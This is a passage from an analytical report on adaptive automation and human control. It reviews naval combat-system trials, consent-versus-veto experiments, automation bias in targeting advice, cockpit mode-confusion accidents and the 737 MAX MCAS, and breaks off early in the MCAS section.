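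Two kinds of trigger can raise the level of automation. One, which the TNO team calls local aiding, is a safety net for a single track and applies regardless of how busy the officer is. It is based on range, because an approaching object's distance shows roughly how much time is left. For example, the machine intervenes if a contact is still unidentified at a set distance, or if the crew has not engaged a hostile missile by a certain point.

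The missile example is the kind of system-invoked shift that the argument from machine speed supports, and the shift comes late, as in Inagaki's model. It also has the same weakness, because De Greef and Arciszewski intend local aiding for an officer who is "postponing a decision with potentially far-reaching consequences", which could describe an officer who is deliberately holding fire as well as one who has frozen.

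Under global aiding, when workload rises, the machine takes over whichever work the officer can give up with the least loss of awareness, and returns it when workload falls. The system predicts workload from the tracks on the screen, using a model by Neerincx with three factors: how much of the time a person is occupied (70 to 80 per cent is the usual limit), how demanding the thinking is, and how often attention has to switch. It estimates time occupied and switching from the number of tracks, and difficulty from the number of unknown, suspect and hostile tracks. It also estimates workload from how well the officer is coping, by counting the tracks on which officer and machine disagree and timing the officer's responses when the machine points out a disagreement.

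Treating disagreement with the machine as a sign of overload is risky in a weapon system. An officer who rightly doubts the machine will disagree with it more often, and so will look overloaded and lose work to it. The Patriot crew that held fire in 2003 when its screen displayed 15 ballistic missiles at once would have met this condition for switching automation on.

To test whether the number of tracks could predict workload, the team had 18 students defend a simulated ship. The scenarios had 9, 19 or 34 tracks, of which 1, 7 or 16 behaved hostilely. The students' workload ratings rose clearly from one scenario to the next. Because the total number of tracks and the number behaving hostilely rose together, the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed to workload.

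The main trial used four warfare officers and four assistants from the Royal Netherlands Navy. After a day of training, each worked through scenarios of about 20 minutes at a workstation with four touch screens. Half of the scenarios were conventional air and surface warfare, and half were anti-smuggling missions in civilian traffic, with a possible terrorist attack. The officers performed clearly better when the system adapted, while their trust and their workload ratings stayed the same. *Adaptive Automation Based on an Object-Oriented Task Model*, which appears to describe the same trial, reports efficiency gains of 60 per cent overall and 65 per cent in the more complicated scenarios, with no negative side effects.

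The result is impressive for realistic work, although it comes from eight people. The trial compared an adaptive system with a non-adaptive one, so it does not show whether the officers would have done as well if they could turn the automation on themselves.

The TNO trial does not show that anyone handed the machine a decision to fire. Engagement is one of the tasks in the design, and an unengaged missile is one of its triggers. But the officers' main job was to build a picture of the sea around them, and the triggers used in the trial were mostly measures of performance. One of the experimenters played the sailors who would operate the gun and the fire-control radar. De Greef and Arciszewski describe no case in which the machine took over weapon release.

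Arciszewski, De Greef and Van Delft (2009), in *Adaptive Automation in a Naval Combat Management System*, describe "working agreements" as a way to keep such a decision with people. Users authorise automation in advance, within a lower and an upper limit. A crew could presumably let the machine identify airliners at SYSTEM while holding engagement at CONSENT, however busy the officers became. In the Patriot accidents, such an agreement would have required a person to approve firing, but it might not have saved the aircraft, because the machine's identification would still have influenced what the soldiers approved.

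### Measuring an overloaded person

TNO first proposed a simpler trigger. In *A Closed-Loop Adaptive System for Command and Control* (de Greef and Arciszewski, 2007), the system learns how quickly an officer normally responds to its signals and offers more help when a response is slow. De Greef and Arciszewski tried this on recordings from an earlier study of naval officers. One officer took 32.9 seconds on average to respond. They added the standard error of that average, 3 seconds, to set the threshold for a slow response at 35.9 seconds.

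In one scenario of about 25 minutes, the officer received 21 signals and answered seven of them too slowly by this standard. A threshold based on the standard error will flag many ordinary responses, because the standard error measures how precisely the average is known, not how widely single responses vary. The signals were also sparse and uneven. One gap lasted more than seven minutes, about four times the estimated time a subsonic sea-skimming missile would take to hit a ship after coming over its radar horizon. Later, five signals arrived within seven seconds.

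Other measures have their own problems:

- Heart rate and similar signals lag, and they can also be high when a person is coping well by trying harder.
- A side task, like Clamann's gauges, shows how much attention a person has to spare. It works in a laboratory, but de Greef and Arciszewski consider an artificial extra task unfeasible in real operations.
- People's own ratings can miss the overload. In the non-adaptive runs of the Dutch trial, officers fell further behind in the smuggling scenarios but rated their workload no higher. They had narrowed their attention to a smaller area around the ship and accepted the risk of missing something outside it. One admitted that his rating should have been at the maximum for much of the time, since he had not finished the work.

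The warfare officers left more signals unanswered than their assistants, especially in the harder scenarios, probably because they were trained to concentrate on threats and leave routine contacts to others. A trigger based on unanswered signals could therefore switch automation on when an officer is prioritizing well rather than overloaded.

The TNO researchers responded by combining measures and trying to predict the load. The computer can estimate how many contacts are about to enter an officer's sector by projecting each track's course a few minutes ahead. This helps with the delay when the contacts are already on the radar, but not when a missile is still below the horizon.

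Even with a good measure of workload, a system can switch back and forth around its threshold. Suppose it takes ten tracks from an officer whenever estimated workload passes 80 on some scale. The estimate drops to 70, so the system returns the tracks, which pushes the estimate to 85, and the cycle repeats. In the brain-signal experiment, the joystick task stayed automatic for only about ten seconds at a time. If a weapon changed modes that often, an officer who had checked half a minute earlier would have little idea which mode it was in.

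Designers can set a lower threshold for returning the work than for taking it, or make the system wait to see whether the problem lasts. Montgomery tested a version in which the computer acted only if performance stayed bad for two further screen updates. The students scored more points and made fewer mode errors, but missed a few more gauge warnings. For a weapon, a lower return threshold would leave automatic fire on for longer, and a waiting period would use up part of the time available.

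### Choosing late or not at all

The difficulty of measuring workload would matter less if operators could be relied on to ask for help. De Greef and Arciszewski think that an overloaded person would very likely neglect the extra job of switching automation on. Calefato, Montanari and Tesauri, in *The Adaptive Automation Design*, repeat the engineer Mica Endsley's list of reasons why an operator may fail to do so in a crisis. The operator may be too busy, incapacitated, unaware that the situation calls for help, or a poor judge of it. The Stark's watch is a good example of operators who were unaware that they needed help.

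The Dutch officers' ratings also suggest that people who cope by quietly doing less may never feel overloaded, and so have no reason to switch the automation on.

But Endsley also thought that letting the system turn itself on and off might be even worse, because the operator would have to accept its decision passively. A supervisor could also make the change. De Greef and Arciszewski think it more feasible for a supervisor to notice a colleague's overload than for the overloaded person to do so, though the supervisor would probably need some independent measure as well. A warship's combat information centre already has such a supervisor, the tactical action officer. Laboratory studies with one student at one screen leave this option out, so they make the choice between operator and machine look starker than it is at sea.

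### From gauges to missiles

The most recent synthesis of the evidence is Johnson's meta-analysis, which pools 35 studies from 2000 to 2025. It expresses each effect in standard deviations, so an effect of 0.5 means the average moved by half the typical spread between people. Adaptive automation reduced workload by about 0.5 standard deviations and improved performance by about 0.35. Triggers based on the operator's state worked best, and triggers based on performance worked worst. Johnson recommends that systems explain each change and let people override it quickly.

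These averages provide little evidence about who should do the switching, because Johnson counted both user-initiated and system-initiated changes as adaptive and compared them with fixed automation or manual work. The figures are also hard to check because the reference list omits some studies the text discusses.

Most studies with military tasks or personnel have not tested who should switch automation on. Mullins and Fiore, in *A Cognitive Efficiency Approach to Assessing Workload-Performance Trade-Offs in Human-Autonomy Teams*, put 28 military personnel through ten simulated combat missions each. Teams performed better for the same mental effort when they had a decision aid that prompted them to switch tasks and let them reallocate work than when they had no aid. Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser, in *Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles*, ran two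 experiments on a simulated reconnaissance mission in which people identified targets and planned routes, with the aim of finding targets rather than shooting them.

Hancock (2013), *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance*, is the study closest to weapon use. Twelve professional pilots flew a simulator in which automation could identify the target, select the weapon and release it. But the study compared manual, partly automated and fully automated conditions, not ways of switching between them.

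The student results should carry over to naval officers, at least in direction, because they concern how attention works. There is no reason to think that officers are immune to mode errors or that making a decision takes none of their attention, and the Dutch trial found that experienced officers misjudged their own workload. Practice would probably reduce the attention that switching requires, and Aegis crews rehearse it for months.

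The measured benefits are much harder to transfer to weapons. In Montgomery's experiment, there was about a 42 per cent chance at each screen update that a gauge needed attention, so help was nearly always useful. Attacks on a ship are far rarer, so a trigger that works well in the laboratory could raise mostly false alarms at sea. Mistakes in the laboratory also have milder consequences. If a computer takes over a joystick at the wrong moment, the student loses a few points and can take back control ten seconds later. None of these experiments tested how often each way of switching would lead to a simulated airliner being shot down.

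## Approving or vetoing: experiments on operator consent

Raising a weapon's autonomy often means moving from management by consent to management by exception: the weapon stops asking for approval and starts waiting for a veto. Suppose a ship's computer proposes to fire at a contact while the officer on watch is busy with another one and does nothing for ten seconds (an invented case):

| Time | Under consent | Under exception |
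|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | The screen shows a request to fire | The screen shows that the ship will fire in ten seconds |
| 5 seconds | The officer is still reading another track | The officer is still reading another track |
| 10 seconds | The ship holds fire, and the request stays on the screen | The ship fires |
| 15 seconds | The officer looks up and can approve, if a shot would still work | The officer looks up and can only try to abort the missile in flight |

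If officers judged equally carefully in both modes, the results should differ only for contacts that they didn't examine in time, and a navy could choose between the modes by considering what those contacts were likely to be. But people approve requests that they have not properly examined, and several experiments have tried to find out how often and why.

### Pilots who approved the wrong thing

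In *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, Olson and Sarter (2001) had 30 Boeing 757 pilots fly eight descent scenarios while air traffic control sent them instructions. The automation proposed how to carry out each instruction, and the pilots could refuse. Every scenario contained a conflict, either because the instruction had incompatible goals or because the automation implemented it badly.

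The pilots often missed the conflict, especially under time pressure, and so let the automation proceed. They did worse when the fault lay in the automation's implementation, and were most likely to miss it when the automation did more than they expected. In *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation*, Olson (2001) explains that pilots in highly automated cockpits tend to check only the indications that should confirm what they expect. They don't check, for example, whether entering a new runway has deleted all the altitude restrictions on a descent, as it does in some flight computers, because they don't expect it to.

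An officer approving a shot could make the same mistake if the approval also released a second interceptor or a whole group of launchers. If Hawley's account of the Patriot shot at the F/A-18 is right, the order to ready the launchers did more than the officer expected.

Olson and Sarter tested only management by consent, so their results don't show that management by exception would have been better. It might well have been worse, since a pilot who wants to veto an action has to notice the same conflict before a deadline.

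### Four drones and a veto window

Ruff, Narayanan and Draper (2002) compared consent, exception and manual control with operators who supervised up to four simulated drones. Consent produced the best performance, situation awareness and trust, according to *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* (Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, 2007). *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell) reports that a later study by Ruff's team found no difference, and that the team didn't distinguish between automating flight, navigation and the mission itself. The advantage of consent in the first study may therefore have had little to do with weapons.

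Cummings and Mitchell held flight and navigation constant and varied only the automated help with the mission. Twelve students and military personnel, three at each of four levels of automation, each supervised four drones attacking simulated air defences. At the highest level, the computer armed and fired the weapons unless the operator vetoed the action within a window of up to 30 seconds. At the other levels, operators armed and fired the weapons themselves. Occasionally a chat message cancelled a target, and the operator had to remember not to fire at it or, at the highest level, to veto the shot.

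Operators wrongly destroyed seven targets in the busy sessions and one in the quiet sessions. Each operator nominally had three chances to make this error in the busy sessions and two in the quiet ones, so the error rates were roughly one in five and one in 24.

Cummings and Mitchell saw signs of automation bias in the exception group, where people relied on the machine without looking for evidence against it. The evidence for this is weak, because the manual group, who fired every weapon themselves, also destroyed more wrong targets than the two middle groups. The differences between levels were not statistically significant, and with three people in each group, only a very large difference could have reached significance. The effect of workload is better supported than the effect of the veto.

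The level that Cummings and Mitchell compare to consent had the worst overall scores in the busy sessions, apparently the opposite of Ruff's first result. But in their experiment the computer recommended changes to the drones' schedule and the operators still fired by hand, so the scores are weak evidence about approving shots.

An experiment by Dunlap and colleagues (2006), which Cummings, Bruni and colleagues describe, comes closer to that. The automation proposed plans for a group of armed drones, including which targets to attack, and an operator could accept, reject or replace each plan. Operators drifted into "automatically accepting the usually correct proposals", a habit that the automation's good record encouraged. They killed more non-targets at the higher levels of automation.

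The length of a veto window also matters. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues put Patriot's at about 15 seconds and treat both of the 2003 shootdowns as failures to veto, although the official accounts of the Tornado shootdown do not specify the mode. As an invented example, suppose that an officer needs 2 seconds to notice a warning, 5 to read the track, 4 to query its identity and 2 to decide and press a button. The officer can handle one contact in 13 seconds, but if a second warning appears at the same moment, its window closes before the officer has finished reading the track. A longer window would help, but the supersonic missile in the earlier time-budget example left only 12 seconds for a decision, so even a 15-second window would close too late for a useful launch.

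### Wrong advice about targets

In *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, Cummings and Guerlain studied a new version of the US Navy's Tomahawk cruise missile that an operator could redirect in flight. They gave 64 students a printed table of missiles and targets and asked which missile to send to a target that had just appeared. Each student did this once with the computer's ranking of the options and once without. For half of the students, the computer's first choice was wrong because of intelligence that its algorithm could not take into account.

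The ranking made decisions faster but not significantly more accurate overall, and students made more errors when it was wrong than when it was right (p = 0.024). They also took no longer over wrong advice than over right advice, though they probably would have if they had noticed the conflict and struggled with it. Some of the extra errors may have occurred because having to weigh an intelligence report makes the problem harder, regardless of the ranking.

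*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) tested how people responded to deliberately uninformative advice. In the first experiment, 135 people saw a rapid series of eight images, each marked as containing enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its mark. The participant said whether it had been marked as enemy or civilian, heard a humanoid robot agree or disagree, chose again, and decided whether to launch a missile. The robot disagreed at random in half of the trials. It had told participants that it could be wrong and that the decision was theirs.

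When the robot disagreed, people reversed their identification 58 per cent of the time. Their accuracy in those cases fell to 54 per cent, from 72 per cent for first choices overall. Participants could look at the unmarked image for as long as they liked, so time pressure explains little of this. Uncertainty probably explains more, since people who reversed had been about 49 per cent confident in their first answer, compared with about 66 per cent for those who kept it.

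Deferring to a machine is sometimes the right choice. If the robot had been right 90 per cent of the time, and its errors had been unrelated to the participant's, then a participant who was right 72 per cent of the time should have deferred, because the participant's own answer would have been correct in only about 22 per cent of disagreements. The participants could not work this out, because nobody told them how accurate the robot was or whether their earlier answers had been right. An officer in combat may have a test record for the machine, but the record may come from conditions very different from those the officer faces.

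Soldiers may do better than these volunteers. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, a target identification task in May 2025. The cadets made a first identification, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. Their trust in the algorithm was better calibrated than that of 702 members of the public in nine countries, similar in age and education, who had done the same task earlier. The cadets were less prone to both automation bias and its opposite, algorithm aversion, in which people reject good advice because a machine gave it.

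Kahn and colleagues think military education may be the reason but say they cannot prove it. Fewer than half of the cadets they contacted completed the survey. The public sample was also surveyed earlier, which may matter because people were quickly getting used to the technology. A 12-minute survey also does not show what the cadets would do in the fourth hour of a missile attack.

### How much is a button press worth?

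The United States' *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), a paper for the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, argues against requiring human control. It reasons that an operator might control every aspect of a weapon yet exercise little, if any, judgment over the use of force if they are "only reflexively pressing a button" to approve its recommendations. It adds that automating basic tasks could give the operator more time to understand the wider situation.

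Dunlap's operators are good evidence for the first half of this argument. Cummings and Mitchell's results offer some support for the second half, because the exception group, which had less to do, scored best on questions about what was currently happening. But that group was no better at predicting what would happen next, and it still let the computer destroy cancelled targets.

Deveraux (2026), in the US Army War College monograph *A Human-Centric Framework*, goes further and says that policy should not fixate on what an operator can do after activating a weapon, because people also exercise judgment when they design it, give it a mission and restrict where it may operate. *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022), from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, likewise counts as control both human interaction during use and limits on the weapon's parameters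 and environment, which still work when the operator has stopped paying attention.

Requiring an operator to act before a weapon fires gives them a chance to withhold fire, even if most people usually don't use it. Holbrook's participants kept their own identification in about 42 per cent of disagreements, and they were less willing to give up "civilian" than "enemy". Removing the button because people press it carelessly would take away the chance to refuse without making anyone more careful.

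Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, offer a way to measure how much the person contributes. Roughly, they take the uncertainty about the outcome that remains once one knows what the machine sensed and recommended, and divide it by the total uncertainty about the outcome:

human share = *H*(outcome | machine) / *H*(outcome),

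where *H* is entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory. Suppose a computer recommends firing at 50 of 100 contacts, and the officer approves 49 of those and never fires at the others. The officer's share is about 7 per cent. If the officer approves only 30, it rises to about 55 per cent. Douer and Meyer conclude that the human share is often low even when people have major functions, and that policies of keeping a human in the loop can therefore mislead.

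The measure captures influence rather than judgment, so an officer who tossed a coin over each recommendation would still have a share of about 62 per cent. An average can also hide the most important decision, since the one contact that the first officer refused might have been an airliner.

Both sides of this argument cite Israel's use in Gaza of Lavender, an AI system that listed people as targets. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) repeats reports that operators spent about 20 seconds on each listed person and were often little more than a rubber stamp. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports of approvals in seconds were probably wrong, and that the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence Israeli commanders had chosen to accept. If so, holding commanders to a stricter threshold would have changed more than giving each operator more time.

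### Making approval more than a reflex

One proposal is to show the officer the reasons against a shot, such as a climbing track or a civilian transponder code. Making this evidence available is not enough, because Cummings and Guerlain's students had the contrary intelligence and many still chose wrongly. Olson cites a simulator study in which nearly a quarter of the pilots who opened the page containing an error failed to see it among the clutter. The contrary evidence probably has to appear next to the request to fire. Morrison, Kelly and colleagues built a prototype for US Navy tactical officers, with displays meant to help them reason about competing explanations of a contact, and studied it with eight experts. But the prototype combined several kinds of display, so the study did not isolate the effect of showing reasons against a shot.

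Designers could also leave out the recommendation. Sarter and Schroeder (2001), whose work Cummings and Guerlain discuss, found that, compared with no advice, accurate advice helped pilots deal with ice on their aircraft and wrong advice made them do worse. They recommended displays that only present information unless the advice is perfectly reliable. Cummings and Guerlain followed this approach for the next Tomahawk prototype, which would list the missiles able to reach a target but not rank them. Deciding without a recommendation takes longer, so a plain "Go" or "Abort" of the kind Inagaki studied may still be better for an officer with only a few seconds.

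Only indirect evidence supports capping the rate of approvals. In Cummings and Mitchell's experiment, almost all the wrong shots came from the busy sessions, and overloaded operators who concentrated on fewer drones for a while did better than those who tried to watch all four. A limit of six requests a minute would give an officer ten seconds for each. Any further requests would have to go to a second officer or go unanswered, so the cap could let missiles through in a saturation attack. A limit on the *proportion* of requests that an officer may approve would be worse, because in a real attack it may be right to approve nearly all of them.

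Letting operators ask for more time is an alternative, but it can add to their workload. In Cummings and Mitchell's experiment, operators under pressure who had the computer's schedule advice requested so many deadline delays that managing them became a further burden.

Holbrook's participants all committed to a judgment before they saw the machine's advice, and this didn't protect them. Asking operators to do the same would still leave a record of any disagreement, which a system could send to a second person before anyone fired.

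The evidence for training is somewhat better. According to a review by Lyell and Coiera (2016), quoted by Kahn and colleagues, people make more automation-bias errors with a system that is always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. Exercises could therefore include plausible requests to fire that the crew ought to refuse. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, recommends qualification standards for users' understanding of a system, and the West Point results are encouraging on this point. But CSET also notes that interfaces contribute to automation bias even in highly trained pilots, and the people who missed the conflicts in Olson and Sarter's scenarios were professional Boeing 757 pilots.

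## How airline pilots lose track of automation modes

Airliner cockpits are the best-studied case of people sharing control with a machine that changes mode. A modern airliner's flight management system can fly the aircraft from just after takeoff to landing. In the early 1990s, pilots could choose among at least five modes just to change altitude, each with its own rules for engines, speed and rate of descent. Short labels on the main flight display show which modes are active.

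*Modes in Supervisory Control Systems* traces mode problems to difficulty identifying the current mode, understanding what the machine does in that mode, and predicting what it will do next. A pilot can have trouble identifying the current mode even if the machine has changed nothing.

### A descent figure in the wrong mode

On 20 January 1992, Air Inter Flight 148, an Airbus A320, hit a mountain while descending towards Strasbourg, and 87 of the 96 people aboard died. On the A320, pilots used the same knob and window to set either a vertical speed or a flight path angle, depending on the mode. In a set of papers for NASA, Nadine Sarter and David Woods, who studied cockpit automation at Ohio State University, point out that the numbers for the two instructions looked almost the same on this kind of display, although pilots would say them quite differently (Sarter and Woods, 1993, in *Cognitive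 Engineering in Aerospace Application*).

The crew probably wanted to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees and dialled in 33 while the system was in vertical speed mode, where 33 meant 3,300 feet per minute. At 150 knots, a 3.3-degree descent is about 880 feet per minute, so the aircraft would have descended almost four times as fast as the pilots intended. French investigators could not prove that this happened and also considered that a pilot might have dialled the wrong number. Airbus later changed the window to show vertical speed with all four digits.

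If the usual explanation is right, the pilots alone chose the mode and still lost track of it. The 2003 order to ready the Patriot launchers may have gone wrong in a similar way, because its effect depended on a mode the officer was not thinking about.

### Indirect mode changes

An indirect mode change is one that no pilot selects at the moment it happens. It can have several causes:

- **A sensed condition.** The aircraft comes close to the altitude that the pilot chose, and the system starts to level off.
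- **A protection limit.** A pilot orders a Boeing 737-300 to climb so steeply that it loses too much speed. The system drops the ordered climb rate and switches to a mode that protects the speed, and the climb rate may change sharply.
- **An earlier setting.** Something the crew entered long before determines what the system does now, or what the pilot's next input will do.

An earlier setting can also prevent a change that pilots expect. One crew told Sarter and Woods that air traffic control had levelled them off at 29,000 feet instead of the planned 31,000, and that the crew had not updated the cruise altitude in the computer. At the point where the descent should have begun, the aircraft stayed level and slowed from 280 to 190 knots while the crew worked out why. Once they started the descent, the computer put the aircraft into a dive of 6,000 feet per minute to return to the planned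 path.

### Finding the point where pilot and machine diverge

Asaf Degani, John Rushby and other researchers have developed formal ways to search for such traps. They model the machine's modes and the events that switch it between them, then model the pilot's simpler understanding of the machine. They run both models through the same events and look for a point where the predicted behaviour differs.

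Sarter and Woods's account of another A320 accident, at Bangalore in 1990, provides a good example. In simplified form, the machine has three modes:

- In *set-rate descent*, the aircraft descends at the rate the pilot chose, and the engines adjust to hold its speed.
- In *capture*, which starts automatically within 200 feet of the chosen altitude, the aircraft begins to level off.
- In *open descent*, the engines go to idle, and the aircraft lowers its nose as far as it must to hold its speed.

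If the pilot selects a lower altitude during capture, the machine enters open descent. If the pilot does the same during a set-rate descent, the aircraft keeps descending at the set rate to the new altitude.

The pilot's mental model has no capture mode. It has one rule for the knob: "If I select a lower altitude, the aircraft keeps descending at my rate until it gets there." Now suppose that the aircraft is descending towards 5,000 feet:

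| Event | Machine's mode | Mode in the pilot's model |
|---|---|---|
| The aircraft descends through 5,300 feet | Set-rate descent | Set-rate descent |
| It passes 5,200 feet, and nobody touches anything | Capture | Set-rate descent |
| At 5,150 feet the pilot selects 4,000 feet | Open descent, engines idle | Set-rate descent to 4,000 feet |

The modes differ from the second row onwards, but the pilot can hardly feel it because the aircraft is still descending. The difference becomes dangerous when the pilot selects 4,000 feet. Had the pilot done so at 5,300 feet, the model would have predicted the result correctly and the selection would have been harmless. At 1,000 feet per minute, that is only nine seconds earlier.

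According to Sarter and Woods, the pilot at Bangalore probably did not realise that the aircraft was within 200 feet of the altitude he had set, and so had no reason to check the mode display after selecting a lower altitude. The crew discovered the problem ten seconds before impact, too late to recover with the engines at idle.

Software can search every combination of machine mode and pilot belief in this way, even for systems too large to check by hand. The search also shows where designers could make repairs. They could remove the transition from capture to open descent, or make capture obvious and teach pilots what the knob does during it. But someone has to specify what pilots believe, and a check against the wrong mental model may miss the transitions that actually confuse them.

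### What pilots did not know about their own aircraft

Sarter and Woods sent a questionnaire to 887 Boeing 737-300 pilots at one airline to learn what pilots believe, and 135 replied. Of these, 45 per cent agreed that the flight management system still had modes and features they did not understand. When asked for examples of surprises, pilots gave 28 reports of mode changes they had not commanded, most often the one that protects the aircraft's speed. The survey cannot show how common such surprises were, because only 15 per cent of the pilots replied and those who had been surprised may have been more likely to do so.

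For a better test, the two researchers had 20 airline pilots fly a one-hour simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Fourteen had an average of about 1,000 hours in computerised cockpits, and six were finishing their training. The flight included events that pilots could handle only if they knew which mode was active or what it would do next.

Just before takeoff, the researchers asked each pilot how to abandon the takeoff at 40 knots. Below 64 knots, if the pilot pulls the levers back without disconnecting the automatic throttle, it will return the engines to takeoff power. Sixteen of the 20 pilots left out that step. Three of them realised their mistake when asked about it directly. Of the four who got it right, one was following standard procedure without knowing the reason.

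Other results were similar:

- Only five pilots could name the two main mode labels that would appear during the takeoff run.
- Five knew the altitude at which the mode for abandoning a landing becomes available.
- Seven knew no way to leave the automatic approach mode once it had locked on to the runway's guidance signals, which they would need to do quickly to avoid another aircraft.
- When the signal guiding the descent failed, some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking at the display from which its markings had vanished.

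Most of these tests measured what pilots could explain or predict, which may differ from what they would do. A pilot who forgets the automatic throttle in conversation might still feel the levers move and hold them back. But several pilots knew the relevant facts and did not apply them. Some gave the wrong procedure for the takeoff, then described the throttle's modes correctly in the debriefing. Others had been unaware of the gaps in their knowledge, including one who said, "I never knew that I did not know this."

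In 1996 a human factors team at the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) reviewed incidents and accidents and reached a similar conclusion, that crews were losing awareness of automation modes, of the aircraft's energy and of nearby terrain "to an unacceptable extent". The journalist David Learmount reported that the FAA had set up the review after a 1994 crash at Nagoya, Japan, in which a pilot tried to overpower the autopilot. The United States adopted new airworthiness standards for flight guidance systems only in 2006, according to the Flight Safety Foundation (2008).

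### Do pilots read the mode display?

Eye-tracking studies have since measured how often pilots look at the labels. The most useful summary is a review for the FAA by Sarter (2024), in *Flight Crew Visual Scanning Techniques on Transport Category Aircraft*. In one study, Björklund and colleagues (2006) recorded 12 professional pilots on simulated flights from Amsterdam to London. The automation changed mode 418 times. Pilots looked at the new label within ten seconds after 47 per cent of the changes, took ten to twenty seconds after another 13 per cent, and never checked it after the remaining 40 per cent.

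Whether a pilot or the automation had started the change made no significant difference to whether pilots checked the display. But failing to check is more dangerous when the automation starts the change, because the pilot may not know that anything has happened, whereas a pilot who has just pressed a button knows that a change is due without looking. The finding is therefore compatible with Montgomery's experiment, in which students made far more mode errors when the computer did the switching.

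Sarter and several colleagues had 20 Boeing 747 pilots fly for an hour in a simulator. *What's it doing now?* (Mumaw, 2000), a Boeing presentation about the study, lists three moments when the researchers put a false label on the mode display without changing how the aircraft flew. Each time, 10 to 12 pilots looked at the label, but only one pilot, on one occasion, noticed that it was wrong. Pilots spent 2.5 per cent of their time looking at the mode display, in glances of about 0.4 seconds, which averages one glance every 16 seconds.

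The pilots may not have been as careless as this sounds. They mostly watched speed, altitude and position, which correctly showed that the aircraft was flying as it should. Mumaw and Billman argue in *Limitations on the use of eye-tracking data to understand operator awareness* that a person can look at an indication without understanding it, and can know something without having looked at it. Attention to the labels also varies between studies. When ten crews flew difficult approaches in a NASA simulator, the monitoring pilot looked at the mode display every four seconds on average.

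Outside the simulator, automation surprises are common but seldom serious. In *Automation surprise*, de Boer and Hurts surveyed 200 Dutch airline pilots, who reported about three surprises a year each. Fewer than 10 per cent of the cases they reviewed put the aircraft into an undesired state. The older findings therefore still broadly hold, but losing track of a mode usually does no harm in an airliner because the crew has time to notice and correct it.

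### What carries over to weapons

The number of modes matters for a weapon as it does for an airliner. Sarter and Woods's most direct advice is to have fewer and simpler modes. Phalanx has only a few, but an Aegis ship with a dozen active doctrine statements effectively has many. When a contact dives and comes under a different statement, the mode changes indirectly, as it did at Bangalore when the aircraft came within 200 feet of its target altitude. Since doctrine statements are if-then rules, a navy could check them formally before a deployment. Software could list every case in which a small change in a track's height or speed removes the need for approval, and the crew could then say whether they had expected each one.

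A change to automatic fire should also be hard to miss. In *Augmented visualization cues on primary flight display* (2019), a green border around the airspeed, altitude or heading reading affected by a mode change improved pilots' awareness and reduced the workload they reported. The slow reactions to the lost guidance signal suggest that a display should signal a change by adding something to the screen rather than removing it. A weapon that stopped showing requests for approval when it went to automatic would have the same flaw. Sarter and Woods also suggest signalling changes by sound or touch, because pilots' eyes are often busy, as an air defence officer's would be.

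The display should show the reason for a change as well as the new mode. Sarter and Woods propose a running history of instructions and machine actions, with a forecast of what the system will do next. On a ship, an officer could see from a line such as "Automatic since 14.02: five missiles inbound, captain's order 3" who had started the change and what to check before reversing it. Sarter and Woods are more doubtful about making the crew confirm every input, because this adds work to automation that is meant to reduce it.

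Training only partly helps. In the questionnaire, 54 per cent of pilots new to computerised cockpits said there were modes they did not understand, against 11 per cent of those who had used such a cockpit before. But experienced pilots also made mistakes in the simulator. Mumaw thinks airlines taught pilots how to operate the modes but too little about why each exists and when to use it. Patriot's fixed drills had much the same weakness.

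### Less time and fewer clues

Some of the cockpit evidence applies poorly to weapons officers because pilots have more time. A pilot can usually check a new mode after 15 seconds without harm. In the earlier example of a supersonic missile, the officer had only 12 seconds to decide on a single shot, so a check after 15 seconds would come too late. Better displays might shorten the delay, but the eye-tracking studies give little reason to expect officers to notice, understand and reverse an unexpected change within a few seconds while also watching the missiles.

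Pilots who neglect the mode labels can often still catch an error because an aircraft in the wrong mode speeds up, slows down or misses its altitude. A weapon that has switched to automatic may behave exactly as it did before until it fires, so its crew depends on the mode display far more than pilots do.

In other ways a weapon crew has the easier job. A pilot has to follow separate modes for speed, direction and altitude at once, while the crew mainly needs to know whether the weapon will fire without them. A ship can assign one sailor to watch for that, but a two-pilot cockpit has nobody to spare. Nobody seems to have tested whether such a sailor would notice a mode change in time.

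## Airliner accidents in which the aircraft changed who was in control

Most automation surprises in airliners do no lasting harm, but in four accidents between 2008 and 2019, people died or were seriously injured after the aircraft itself changed how much control its pilots had. On two Boeing 737 MAX flights, software pushed the nose down because of one bad sensor reading, and everyone aboard died. An Airbus over the Indian Ocean dived twice for a similar reason, but its crew landed it. The fourth aircraft, an Air France Airbus, reduced its own autonomy when its autopilot returned control to the pilots, who then stalled the aircraft and crashed into the Atlantic.

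### How MCAS worked on the 737 MAX

The 737 MAX has larger engines than its predecessor, mounted higher and farther forward. Near a stall and in hard manoeuvres, these changes made the control column feel lighter than US regulations allow. To correct this, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that lowers the nose by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. The FAA (2020), in its review of the aircraft's return to service, describes MCAS as a way to give the column the required feel, although press accounts often describe it as protection against stalling.

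MCAS could act only when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up. A high reading from one of the aircraft's two sensors for angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air, was enough to trigger it. The FAA notes that airliners do not normally fly in the conditions MCAS was meant for. In everyday service, a high reading was therefore probably more likely to come from a faulty sensor than from a real approach to a stall. The missile labels on Patriot's screens in 2003 had a similar weakness.

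The US National Transportation Safety Board describes what happened next in NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019):

1. MCAS moved the stabiliser to lower the nose, for up to about ten seconds at a time in the accidents.
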